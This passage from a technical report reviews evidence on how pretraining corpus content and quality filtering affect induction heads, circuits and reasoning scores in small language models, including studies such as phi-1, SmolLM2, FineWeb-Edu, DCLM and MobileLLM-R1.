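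Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary to 60 such runs:

reliability needed = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

The boundary is approximate. For instance, at a frequency of 10%, heads already formed at a reliability of 30%. The boundary still qualifies the finding that data affects only the pace, because on one side of it the heads did not form during the billion tokens of training.

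Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. In fully artificial languages with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, an induction head formed only when a few tokens were very common, most were rare, and tokens fell into categories whose members behaved alike. Natural language has all these properties. With much more repetition, neither the categories nor the distribution made a difference. But if the current token gave no information about the next one, no head passed the main test for induction, no matter how much repetition the text contained.

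The training settings also affect the timing. With B sequences in a batch and C tokens in each sequence, Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads start to form after about

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%, so a comparison of two corpora should keep batch size and sequence length fixed. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, but it may matter in smaller models. With the same batch size and sequence length, the period Chen and colleagues identified ended around step 800 in Pythia's 160-million-parameter model but around step 2,000 in its 14-million-parameter model.

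### What a quality filter might remove

A quality filter that favours educational prose might well discard some of the text that most helps induction heads, such as strings of repeated nonsense or files of encoded colour settings. Text that a human reader would consider low quality can therefore still be useful for training a circuit.

Discarding such text probably does little harm in practice. Almost any passage of a couple of thousand tokens repeats some names and phrases, so filtering is unlikely to push a normal corpus below the boundary. Xu's 124-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, has working induction heads. Filtering is more likely to delay the formation of these heads slightly, which may make no difference by the end of training.

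There is even less reason to think the same text would help reasoning, because induction is one simple operation and a word problem needs several different ones. A model may need induction heads to use its context well and still gain nothing from forming them sooner. Aoyama and colleagues found that models that formed them earlier did not always reach a lower final loss. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the loss, but larger batches raised the loss again. This comparison changed the batch size and not the text, but it shows that the timing of induction heads is a poor measure of how well training has gone.

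### Attention layers trained on simple rules

If structure in the text matters more than meaning, a model might learn something useful from meaningless text. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, using two-layer transformers whose internal vectors had only 16 numbers for most tasks. They pretrained each model on sequences generated by a simple rule, then fine-tuned it on a task such as sorting, addition or finding an item in a long list (the "haystack" task). Both stages used a targeted training signal, unlike ordinary pretraining.

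The pretraining rules included repeating the input ("Identity"), removing duplicates ("Set"), and running a cellular automaton, in which each cell of a row changes according to its neighbours. For every task, pretraining on at least one rule gave better results than starting from random weights, but different rules helped different tasks. On multiplication, pretraining on a suitable rule beat pretraining on web text.

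To find which parts of the pretrained models carried the benefit, Shinnick and colleagues transferred only some of each model's layers and started the rest from random weights. After Identity pretraining, transferring the whole model gave 18.8% accuracy on the haystack task, while transferring only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The attention layers had learned something general about finding and copying earlier items, but the MLP layers had apparently become so specialised in the pretraining rule that they interfered with learning the new task.

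The researchers then combined the attention layers from one model with the MLP layers from another. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Transferred parts | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set, whole model | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Set, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Automaton, whole model | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
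| Automaton, MLPs only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Set attention with automaton MLPs | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The combined model did well on all four tasks, which neither source model did. Its advantage on any single task is less certain because results varied a lot between runs. The 88.9% result, for example, has a spread of 27 points.

Pretraining can also help by giving the weights a better overall size. Shinnick and colleagues tested this by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared for the haystack task and addition. Much of it remained for sorting and language modelling, so the size of the weights seems to explain part of the benefit on those tasks. The experiments moved whole layers and identified no individual heads, so they show that different rules affect different parts of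 a network but not which circuits formed.

### Bracket languages before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach with Pythia-160M, a standard language model. They trained it briefly on a formal language, whose strings follow exact rules, and then on 665 million tokens of web text. Most of their formal languages consist of brackets that must all be closed. In one version the pairs must nest, as in ([{}]), and in another they may cross, as in ([{])}.

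The version with crossing brackets worked best. About 30 million tokens of it lowered the later loss on web text more than the same amount of extra web text did, and made the model better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Longer training on brackets was less helpful and eventually harmful. Random strings made the later loss worse, so the benefit did not come from just any early training. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples without following the bracket rule. All of these did worse than the actual bracket strings, so the benefit did not come from these simple statistics either.

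One of the other languages repeats a random string exactly, as in 123123. Training on it should favor induction heads more than training on almost any natural text. It improved grammatical judgements but did not reduce loss on web text, however long the training lasted. Hu and colleagues did not look for induction heads in these models, but the result is further reason to doubt that learning to copy early makes a better language model.

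Hu and colleagues explain the results with two conditions. A useful language should have a hierarchical structure, and a transformer should be able to learn its rule in a way that extends to longer strings. The crossing brackets meet both conditions. Properly nested brackets of several types meet only the first, but they came second, ahead of a language with one bracket type, which meets both. The results therefore support the first condition more than the second.

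To see whether the model reused the same components, the researchers identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for the bracket language. After training the model on web text, they kept only those heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model did clearly better with these heads than with random sets of the same size, and also better than with the other half. This is good evidence that heads shaped by one kind of text remain important for another. It would be stronger if the random sets had also matched the chosen heads in how many came from each layer.

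The benefit also appeared in Pythia-1B, which is slightly above the one-billion cut-off. It reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Those 1.63 billion tokens are about 0.5% of the normal Pythia run, so the benefit may shrink with longer training. The tests covered grammar and the recall of repeated lists, not reasoning.

### Documents that influence reasoning answers

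Influence functions can also target a model's answer instead of a component. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applies them this way to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, far larger than the models considered here. The study ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation, and the models wrote out their working.

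A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually had a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task. Different factual questions, however, mostly depended on different documents. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question contained its answer for 55% of the questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For mathematical questions, the top 500 almost never contained the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

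Many of the influential documents for slope questions explained or demonstrated how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. Code was also more common among the most influential documents than in the corpus as a whole, whether their influence was helpful or harmful. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers. They suggest that developers could focus on text that demonstrates varied procedures, without trying to cover every case.

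This supports the idea that worked steps make training data better, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not retrain the models without the procedural documents. When they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. That result supports the method for estimating influence but does not test the claim about pretraining. The estimates also cover only MLP weights, so they leave out any effect of the documents on attention heads.

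Small models might gain less than larger ones from a general demonstration and need examples closer to the question. Ruis and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract connection to the answer. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they ranked text for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top samples were more often tables and lists with a repeated format, and less often exact repetition, than in Pythia. This comparison is only suggestive, because they did not retrain the OLMo-2 models and the two corpora differ.

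### A map of the corpus

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared whole regions of a corpus because scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret. Their main model was OLMo3-7B, again much larger than the small models this report covers. They sorted its training text into 576 groups by topic and format, sampled 5.68 million documents, and used a related gradient-based method to estimate each group's influence on four benchmarks. These were SocialIQA (everyday social situations), ARC-Challenge (school science), and the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

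They then tested the map through unlearning, which is further training that makes a model forget chosen text. For each benchmark, they compared forgetting the most influential groups with forgetting random text on the same topics.

| Benchmark | Correlation of its map with SocialIQA's | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the influential text, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
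| SocialIQA | | 1.60 (1.3 to 2.2) |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.55) |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.06 | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.42) |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −0.26 (−0.43 to −0.09) |

SocialIQA's map differed from those of the other three benchmarks, which closely resembled one another (correlations of 0.76 to 0.86). SocialIQA's was also the only map that clearly passed the unlearning test. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random text did slightly more damage than forgetting the text its map identified. The study therefore supports a link between certain text and social questions, but offers no comparable support for science reasoning.

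Even for SocialIQA, reasoning is hard to distinguish from familiarity with a style. The most helpful group was text on literary topics in a customer-support format, with a lot of dialogue and many instances of "I" and "you". It might help because the model learns to infer what people want, or just because the text resembles the questions. The close match between ARC-Challenge and the MMLU science questions also fits the view that ARC measures knowledge as much as inference.

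In the August 2026 version of the paper, Matlin and colleagues report that the selective effect of unlearning also holds in two other 7-billion-parameter models trained on different open corpora. The map differed between corpora, so a developer could not assume that a list of useful topics from one corpus applies to another.

### Measuring circuits and reasoning together

None of these studies varied corpus quality and then measured both circuits and reasoning in the same small models. Chen et al. and Aoyama et al. measured induction heads but not reasoning, while Ruis et al. and Matlin et al. measured the influence of training text on answers but did not look for circuits. Shinnick et al. come closest, but they used tiny models and algorithmic tasks.

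A direct test would train small models of the same design on a filtered and an unfiltered corpus, with several random seeds each, and measure a circuit and a reasoning task in all of them. If the filtered corpus improved reasoning, the researchers could ablate the circuit in both sets of models to see how much of the gain depended on it:

share of gain that depends on the circuit = 1 − (gain with the circuit ablated / gain with it intact)

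If filtering raised accuracy by 6 points in intact models but by only 2 points after the ablation, two-thirds of the gain would depend on the ablated heads. Ablating matched random heads would serve as the control. The ablation must not reduce both the filtered-data and unfiltered-data models to guessing, because the gain would then vanish whatever its cause. The task would also have to be easy enough for a small model to score well above chance, which rules out many of the usual reasoning benchmarks.

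## Corpus comparisons at fixed model size

Researchers have often done half of that test by training identical models on different corpora and comparing their benchmark scores, without looking for circuits. Most of these experiments use models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, just above this report's limit for a small model. Controlled results from smaller models come mainly from programming tasks and from corpora of tens of millions of words.

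### Stories and textbooks

*TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, made the case that a small model can do far more with the right text. Its corpus consists of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from it to write several paragraphs of consistent, almost perfectly grammatical English. GPT-2 small, which is more than ten times larger, can rarely stay coherent beyond a few words. But Eldan and Li changed the task along with the corpus, because their models only had to write stories in a tiny vocabulary. The result therefore shows that simple English needs little capacity, but it doesn't show that training on simple text makes a better general model.

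Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, applied a similar idea to Python. They argued that much public code teaches little because it depends on other files or only sets parameters. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 files for their value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on the ratings selected about 6 billion tokens from a collection of more than 35 billion. GPT-3.5 also wrote Python textbooks totaling fewer than a billion tokens.

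"Textbooks Are All You Need" presents phi-1, its main model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, as well as models with 350 million. The table shows how the smaller models did on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require writing a short Python function.

| Training text | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | 29 |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% | 33 |
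| The same, then fine-tuning on synthetic exercises | 45% | 74 |

The sampling error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3 percentage points here, so the four extra problems solved when textbooks were added could be due to chance. The evidence for filtering is stronger, because the unfiltered model had stopped improving after about 200 billion tokens, while the filtered one scored higher after about 75 billion. The filtered model went through its text about 12 times and the unfiltered one about six, but this extra repetition is unlikely to explain the gain, because models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

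Fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises produced by far the largest gain. The exercises have the same format as HumanEval, a description of a function followed by its code, so they train the model for that kind of task, and the gain is a poor guide to the effect of pretraining text.

### Leaked tests and borrowed knowledge

One objection is that GPT-3.5 may have reproduced HumanEval problems, or close variants of them, when it wrote the exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for shared sequences of 13 words and found four matches, all coincidental. This check is weak. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that overlap searches miss reworded HumanEval problems, and that only a check by another language model catches them reliably.

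The researchers' other checks were better. They removed every exercise that resembled a test problem in meaning or code structure, 354,000 of the 880,000, and retrained the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1 on the rest. It still solved 45% of HumanEval, compared with 41.5% for the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder. But the whole lead came from problems that had a close match among the original exercises. On the 48 problems without one, the retrained phi-1 solved 27% and StarCoder 31%, a difference of two problems. Under narrower definitions of a match, phi-1 was three or four points ahead on the unmatched problems. The two models were therefore about equal on unfamiliar problems, which is impressive given how much smaller phi-1 is.

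A separate team also wrote 50 new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Gunasekar and colleagues write that these grades rank the models in the same order as HumanEval, but their figures don't quite support this. The 350-million-parameter model beat StarCoder 45% to 34% on HumanEval but lost to it 45% to 51% on the new problems. It still far outscored an older code model of the same size, which got 19% there. The phi training text does improve performance, but by less than the HumanEval scores suggest.

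Another objection is that the training text contains a stronger model's knowledge. Gunasekar and colleagues reply that they used GPT-4 only to avoid tedious human annotation, and that GPT-3.5's text contained many errors. This answers only part of the objection, because a synthetic textbook can condense what GPT-3.5 learned from a far larger corpus. A comparison at equal token counts therefore leaves out much of the data and computation used to produce each token.

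Test material can leak into web corpora as well as synthetic ones. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) addresses this by measuring how well models compress fiction, news, scientific papers and code collected for each evaluation soon after publication, when few models can have trained on them. But compression is another form of next-token loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee better reasoning.

### How a quality classifier works

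Developers can't ask a large model to read trillions of tokens, so they have it rate a sample and train a cheap classifier to imitate the ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this produced FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The instructions asked for material at the level of grade school or middle school, so that the model would not simply favour technical papers. A fixed embedding model turns each page into a vector e, and the classifier computes

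score = w · e + b

where w and b are fitted to 410,000 of the ratings. The developers rounded this score to a whole number and kept pages that got at least 3. On the ratings they had held back, the classifier's decisions had an F1 score of 82%, which combines how many good pages it finds with how many of its choices are right.

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 reduces the corpus from 5.4 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). FineWeb's developers chose 3 after tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens. The rating instructions mention exercises with solutions under the fourth point and require detailed reasoning for the fifth, so with a threshold of 3, a page can pass if it describes volcanoes clearly but has no worked steps.

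*DataComp-LM* (2024), the source of the DCLM corpus, defines quality differently. Its classifier learned to distinguish 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages. The good examples were instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers then kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples.

The choice of examples of good text affected the results considerably. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers, models with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.0 over 22 tasks with DCLM's classifier and 35.7 with one that used Wikipedia as its example of good text. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered DCLM's score to 38.7. In models with about a billion parameters, the classifier raised the average from 27.5 to 30.2, more than any other filter compared. The developers had too little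 compute to measure properly how much such scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The two classifiers select rather different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran versions of both on the same web crawl and compared the 1,000 websites that each favoured most. Only 368 were on both lists.

### School knowledge and everyday situations

FineWeb's developers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each corpus. Educational filtering raised the model's score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC from 46% to 57%. With filtering, the model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion tokens of the next-best open corpus.

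Most of this looks like a gain in school knowledge. The classifier favours topics such as education and history over business, entertainment and travel. Training on the filtered corpus lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia's mathematics pages, but raised it from 13.7 to 19.0 on Wikipedia's arts and entertainment pages and from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit.

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) compares FineWeb-Edu directly with DCLM, again using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

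| Benchmark | What it mainly asks about | Guessing | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam subjects | 25 | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | School science | about 25 | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 25 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | 25 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common knowledge | 20 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
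| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 50 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu was better on tests of school subjects and DCLM on tests of everyday situations. None of these tests requires a long chain of steps, so the table can't show which corpus is better for multi-step reasoning. FineWeb-Edu's advantage on MMLU may not last. Ben Allal and colleagues found that, after 8 trillion tokens of training, a larger share of DCLM slightly improved MMLU scores when the model had to answer with a letter.

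Leaked test questions probably do not explain the scores. DCLM's developers removed every passage they could find that matched a question from MMLU or HellaSwag, then retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag. But they searched only for exact matches, so they would have missed reworded questions.

The effect of repeating data is a bigger gap in the evidence. A run of 350 billion tokens uses about a quarter of FineWeb-Edu, so it doesn't have to repeat any pages. SmolLM2's 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, and its recipe would have gone through FineWeb-Edu about two and a half times in the first 6 trillion. Strict filtering may therefore hurt long runs by forcing them to repeat data, which the short comparison doesn't test.

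### Worked mathematics and code

The best evidence on worked steps comes from mathematics, again with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ben Allal and colleagues started from a checkpoint that had trained on 3 trillion tokens, mostly web text. They trained each copy of it on another 60 billion tokens from one mathematics corpus and 40 billion from the earlier mixture. With InfiMM-WebMath, an existing corpus, the best score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was 14%. The researchers thought existing mathematics corpora contained too many academic papers and too few step-by-step solutions.

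FineMath is a corpus of pages that a classifier selected for worked reasoning at middle school and high school level. Training on its strictest version doubled the GSM8K score and multiplied the score on MATH, a harder set of problems, by six. Because the pages also had to suit school students, the comparison does not separate the effect of worked steps from that of easier mathematics. The gains are still more direct evidence of better reasoning than a rise in MMLU, because word problems take several steps to solve.

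The researchers checked FineMath for test questions by looking for shared sequences of 13 words, which has the same weakness as the check on phi-1. The effect of repeating data was less predictable. Filtering InfiMM-WebMath in the same way gave a corpus of 8.5 billion tokens that stopped helping partway through training, and Ben Allal and colleagues suspect that repetition was the cause. But the strictest version of FineMath, with only 10 billion tokens, kept helping even though it was repeated almost as often.

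In the full SmolLM2 run, the average mathematics score rose from 7.3 to 22.1 in the last of four stages, when the developers added FineMath. In that stage they also lowered the learning rate to zero and added a small amount of data derived from GSM8K's training questions. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gain, so the run does not show how much of it came from FineMath.

Many developers add program code to try to improve general reasoning. Ben Allal and colleagues cite Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), whose experiments include a 470-million-parameter model, as finding that code improves reasoning and world knowledge in ordinary language. Following that work, they included code in SmolLM2's training from the start, at 10% of the mixture. Comparing SmolLM2's training stages can't confirm the effect, because the shares of code and mathematics rose together. Filtering the code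 for educational value raised scores from 20.7% to 25.6% on HumanEval, which tests programming rather than general reasoning.

Some standard web filters remove code unintentionally. One FineWeb rule drops any page with a curly bracket, which excludes a good deal of JavaScript and C. FineWeb's developers adopted the rule from an older corpus after tests on HellaSwag, which contains no code, so the tests could not have revealed a loss of state tracking. They also discard pages where duplicated lines make up at least 10% of the characters, although repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads.

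Instead of discarding poor pages, developers can have a language model rewrite them. Nemotron-CC reports that rewriting reduces noise in low-quality pages and produces new variants of good ones. Its main results come from models with 8 billion parameters. As with the phi textbooks, the training text may pass on knowledge from the model that wrote it.

### SmolLM2 at 135 and 360 million parameters

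SmolLM2's two smaller models needed a different recipe. Ben Allal and colleagues reran their data comparisons at the full training length of 2 trillion tokens for the 135-million-parameter model and 4 trillion for the 360-million-parameter model. The best web text was DCLM further filtered with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They removed pages that scored 0 and reduced the share of those that scored 1 or 2.

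The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on its best mathematics data only at the end, but the smaller models did better with a single mixture throughout, which included filtered code, FineMath and synthetic textbooks. This fits the idea that a small model learns less from rare material when it also has to fit common text, because a constant mixture always includes mathematics. The smaller models' shorter training might also explain the result. Ben Allal and colleagues describe the winning mixture but don't give scores for the alternatives, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

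### Scores close to guessing

Small models often do little better than chance on benchmarks, and a comparison of corpora then compares mostly noise. DCLM's developers put different tests on one scale with

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. FineWeb-Edu's rise on MMLU from 33% to 37% is a 12% improvement in the raw score. On the centred scale, it goes from 0.11 to 0.16, about half as much again.

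Rescaling shows how far a score is from chance but does not reduce the noise. When DCLM compared classifiers using 7-billion-parameter models, MMLU scores ranged from 24.2% to 29.2%, and half were no better than guessing. A ranking of corpora based on those scores would mean very little, and the problem is usually worse for a model a tenth of that size.

Question format also affects scores. A model may identify the correct answer from its text but fail to match it to its letter, so evaluators often compare the probabilities of the written answers instead of the letters. SmolLM2's 1.7-billion-parameter model scored above chance with letters after training on 8 trillion tokens, although earlier work had suggested that this was difficult for small models.

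Probabilities can also reveal progress that accuracy hides. Singh and colleagues use the Brier loss,

Brier loss = Σ (q(j) − y(j))²

where q(j) is the model's probability for option j, and y(j) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and its favourite wrong answer 0.35, with 0.25 and 0.20 for the other two. The loss is 0.865. If better text raises the right answer to 0.30 and lowers the other two to 0.20 and 0.15, the loss falls to 0.675, although the model still chooses the same wrong answer.

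### An encyclopedia against everyday speech

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of corpora in models below a billion parameters. It compares the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the 2026 text for BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM text includes speech to children, other dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and further sources. Britannica's articles average 1,089 words, while BabyLM's documents average about nine. The average sentence has 20 words in Britannica and fewer than eight in BabyLM.

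The researchers took samples of 10 million and 37 million words from each corpus. On each sample, they trained models with 58, 360 and 705 million parameters from random weights. They distilled some of the 58-million-parameter models by also training them to match the averaged predictions of two larger models. Those larger models had been trained only on the same corpus, so distillation added no outside knowledge. The researchers repeated every run with a second random seed.

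Two of the five tests matter most here. BLiMP measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. In Entity Tracking, a test of state tracking, the model reads about a series of changes, such as objects moving between boxes, and has to pick the correct final state. Guessing scores 20%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the first seed. The last column shows Britannica's lead over BabyLM on Entity Tracking with each seed, which is negative where BabyLM was ahead.

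| Model | BLiMP, Britannica | BLiMP, BabyLM | Entity Tracking, Britannica | Entity Tracking, BabyLM | Britannica's lead, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 million words** | | | | | |
| Llama, 360 million | 61.5 | 69.6 | 26.1 | 17.8 | 8.4 / 8.1 |
| GPT-2, 705 million | 62.6 | 70.3 | 25.4 | 17.4 | 8.0 / 16.5 |
| GPT-J, 705 million | 62.4 | 68.4 | 36.5 | 24.3 | 12.3 / 4.6 |
| 58 million | 63.0 | 69.9 | 26.1 | 23.1 | 3.0 / −6.5 |
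| 58 million, distilled | 64.7 | 71.8 | 37.1 | 14.8 | 22.3 / 17.0 |
| **37 million words** | | | | | |
| Llama, 360 million | 65.5 | 74.3 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 2.3 / 1.5 |
| GPT-2, 705 million | 64.9 | 75.0 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 13.7 / −7.4 |
| 58 million | 64.7 | 74.6 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 5.5 / 12.2 |
| 58 million, distilled | 66.0 | 76.3 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 4.7 / 5.1 |

Models trained on BabyLM scored higher on BLiMP than those trained on Britannica in all 20 comparisons, which include a second distilled model not in the table. The Britannica models scored higher on Entity Tracking in 18. BabyLM's text breaks into 37% more tokens, so its models had trained for more steps. To control for this, Vaira and colleagues retrained four of the BabyLM models on 10 million words with the same number of steps as their Britannica counterparts. All four still scored higher on BLiMP. The Britannica models still led on Entity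 Tracking in three of the four comparisons, but the undistilled 58-million-parameter model trained on BabyLM scored 1.3 points higher than its counterpart.

The BLiMP result is solid, with scores well above chance and a gap of 6 to 11 points in every case. The Entity Tracking result is weaker because seven of the nine BabyLM scores in the table are below the 20% expected from guessing. A model can consistently score below chance only if something biases it toward wrong answers, perhaps their wording. In the distilled model trained on 37 million words, more than half of Britannica's lead comes from BabyLM scoring below chance, and Britannica's own score is only 1.8 points above chance.

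More text also lowered the distilled Britannica model's Entity Tracking score, from 37.1% to 21.8%, which is odd if the higher score reflected a real ability to track objects. Averaging its teachers' predictions directly gave only 25.2%, so the higher score did not simply come from them. With 10 million words of training text, distillation raised the Entity Tracking score by 11 points on Britannica and lowered it by 8 on BabyLM. Vaira and colleagues have no explanation for this and treat the size of the effect as sensitive to training details.

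The test also cut off the beginning of long prompts, which may have contained the starting position. The models read 128 tokens at a time, and a prompt with four or five changes can be nearly twice as long. Britannica stayed ahead when the researchers allowed 256 tokens, though by only 0.3 points in one pair. A useful control would give the models the answer options without the story. If the Britannica model still scored 37%, it would be responding to the wording of the options and not tracking anything.

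Vaira and colleagues suggest that long passages that stay on one topic and often refer back to the same things may suit the test. This is plausible, but the two corpora differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes that whether a corpus resembles what children hear has little effect on grammatical scores. That need not conflict with BabyLM's lead on BLiMP, which could come from short sentences or varied sources instead of speech to children.

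### Why one scale of quality is not enough

Suppose that each corpus c had a single quality q(c), and that better text raised the score on every test t:

score(t, c) = f(t, q(c)), where f rises with q

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM rank differently depending on the test. At 1.7 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu leads by 4.0 points on ARC and trails by 3.9 on CommonsenseQA, with all four scores well above chance. If data quality were a single scale, any two corpora would rank the same way on every test, apart from noise. Vaira and colleagues' results suggest a similar disagreement in much smaller models and extend it to state tracking, but the Entity Tracking scores are low, so these results are supporting evidence rather than proof.

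The same disagreement appears when developers choose examples for a classifier. DCLM's developers found that Wikipedia was a poor example of good text. In *Quality Classifier Comparison*, a brief log of experiments with 1.4-billion-parameter models, using Wikipedia and scientific papers as examples gave especially good results on one set of evaluations, while using a question-and-answer site gave the best results on another.

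Even for a single set of tests, the value of a source depends on what else is in the corpus. DCLM replaced a third of each of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers, and trained models of about a billion parameters on the mixtures. The average centred score rose by 2.2 points for C4, an older and lightly filtered corpus, and fell by 1.2 points for DCLM's own corpus.

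## Pretraining data after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Corpus comparisons usually stop at the end of pretraining, but developers rarely release a reasoning model without further training. They fine-tune it on worked solutions, often written by a larger model. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Some also add a mid-training stage, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower mixture with more mathematics and code. The evidence suggests that part of the advantage of a better pretraining corpus survives these later stages, though the choice of fine-tuning data can matter more.

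### How MobileLLM-R1 selects its text

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasoning models that Meta trained from scratch, with 140, 360 and 950 million parameters. The researchers wanted to show that a small model can learn to reason without the tens of trillions of tokens that Alibaba uses for Qwen. They selected about 2 trillion tokens of open data and trained each model on 4.2 trillion tokens, repeating much of the text.

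They built their own test sets to avoid tuning the mixture on benchmarks. From each source corpus, they kept the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored above 4. They then asked a language model whether each document belonged in a test of reasoning, and kept the 10% with the highest probability of a yes. Removing near-duplicates left about 10,000 examples per corpus, which they grouped into tests of code, mathematics and general knowledge.

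The next step was to train models on all the sources but one and measure

impact of a source = loss on the test text without it − loss with it

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu hurt results most on all three tests, including code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of web text. However, their test documents had all passed FineWeb-Edu's own classifier, which may have biased the result toward that corpus. StarCoder, a code corpus, helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a mathematics corpus, helped code.

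They set the mixture with influence functions, applied to the loss on the test text. The weight of source g is

weight(g) = ρ(g) / Σ ρ, where ρ(g) = (1/N(g)) Σ influence(x) · length(x)

Here N(g) is the number of tokens in the source, and the second sum runs over its sampled documents x. A source's share depends on its average influence per token, summed over the three tests and ten checkpoints, with later checkpoints counting more. This mixture gave lower perplexity on standard benchmarks than sampling all the sources equally.

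The final recipe repeats some datasets far more than others. OpenWebMath has only 12.6 billion tokens but makes up 7% of the first 2 trillion training tokens and 23% of the next 2 trillion, so training went through it about 48 times, compared with fewer than two times for FineWeb-Edu. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether less repetition would have worked as well.

Mid-training added two rounds of 100 billion tokens. Before each round, the researchers used the current model to recalculate influence and dropped documents that no longer helped. After two rounds, most documents had an influence of zero or less.

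### Scores against Qwen3 and older open models

The hardest test in the comparison is the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives each finished model's accuracy in percent, with AIME scores averaged over 64 attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens before fine-tuning | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
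| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 949 million | 4.2 trillion | 74.0 | 67.5 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 596 million | 36 trillion | 73.0 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
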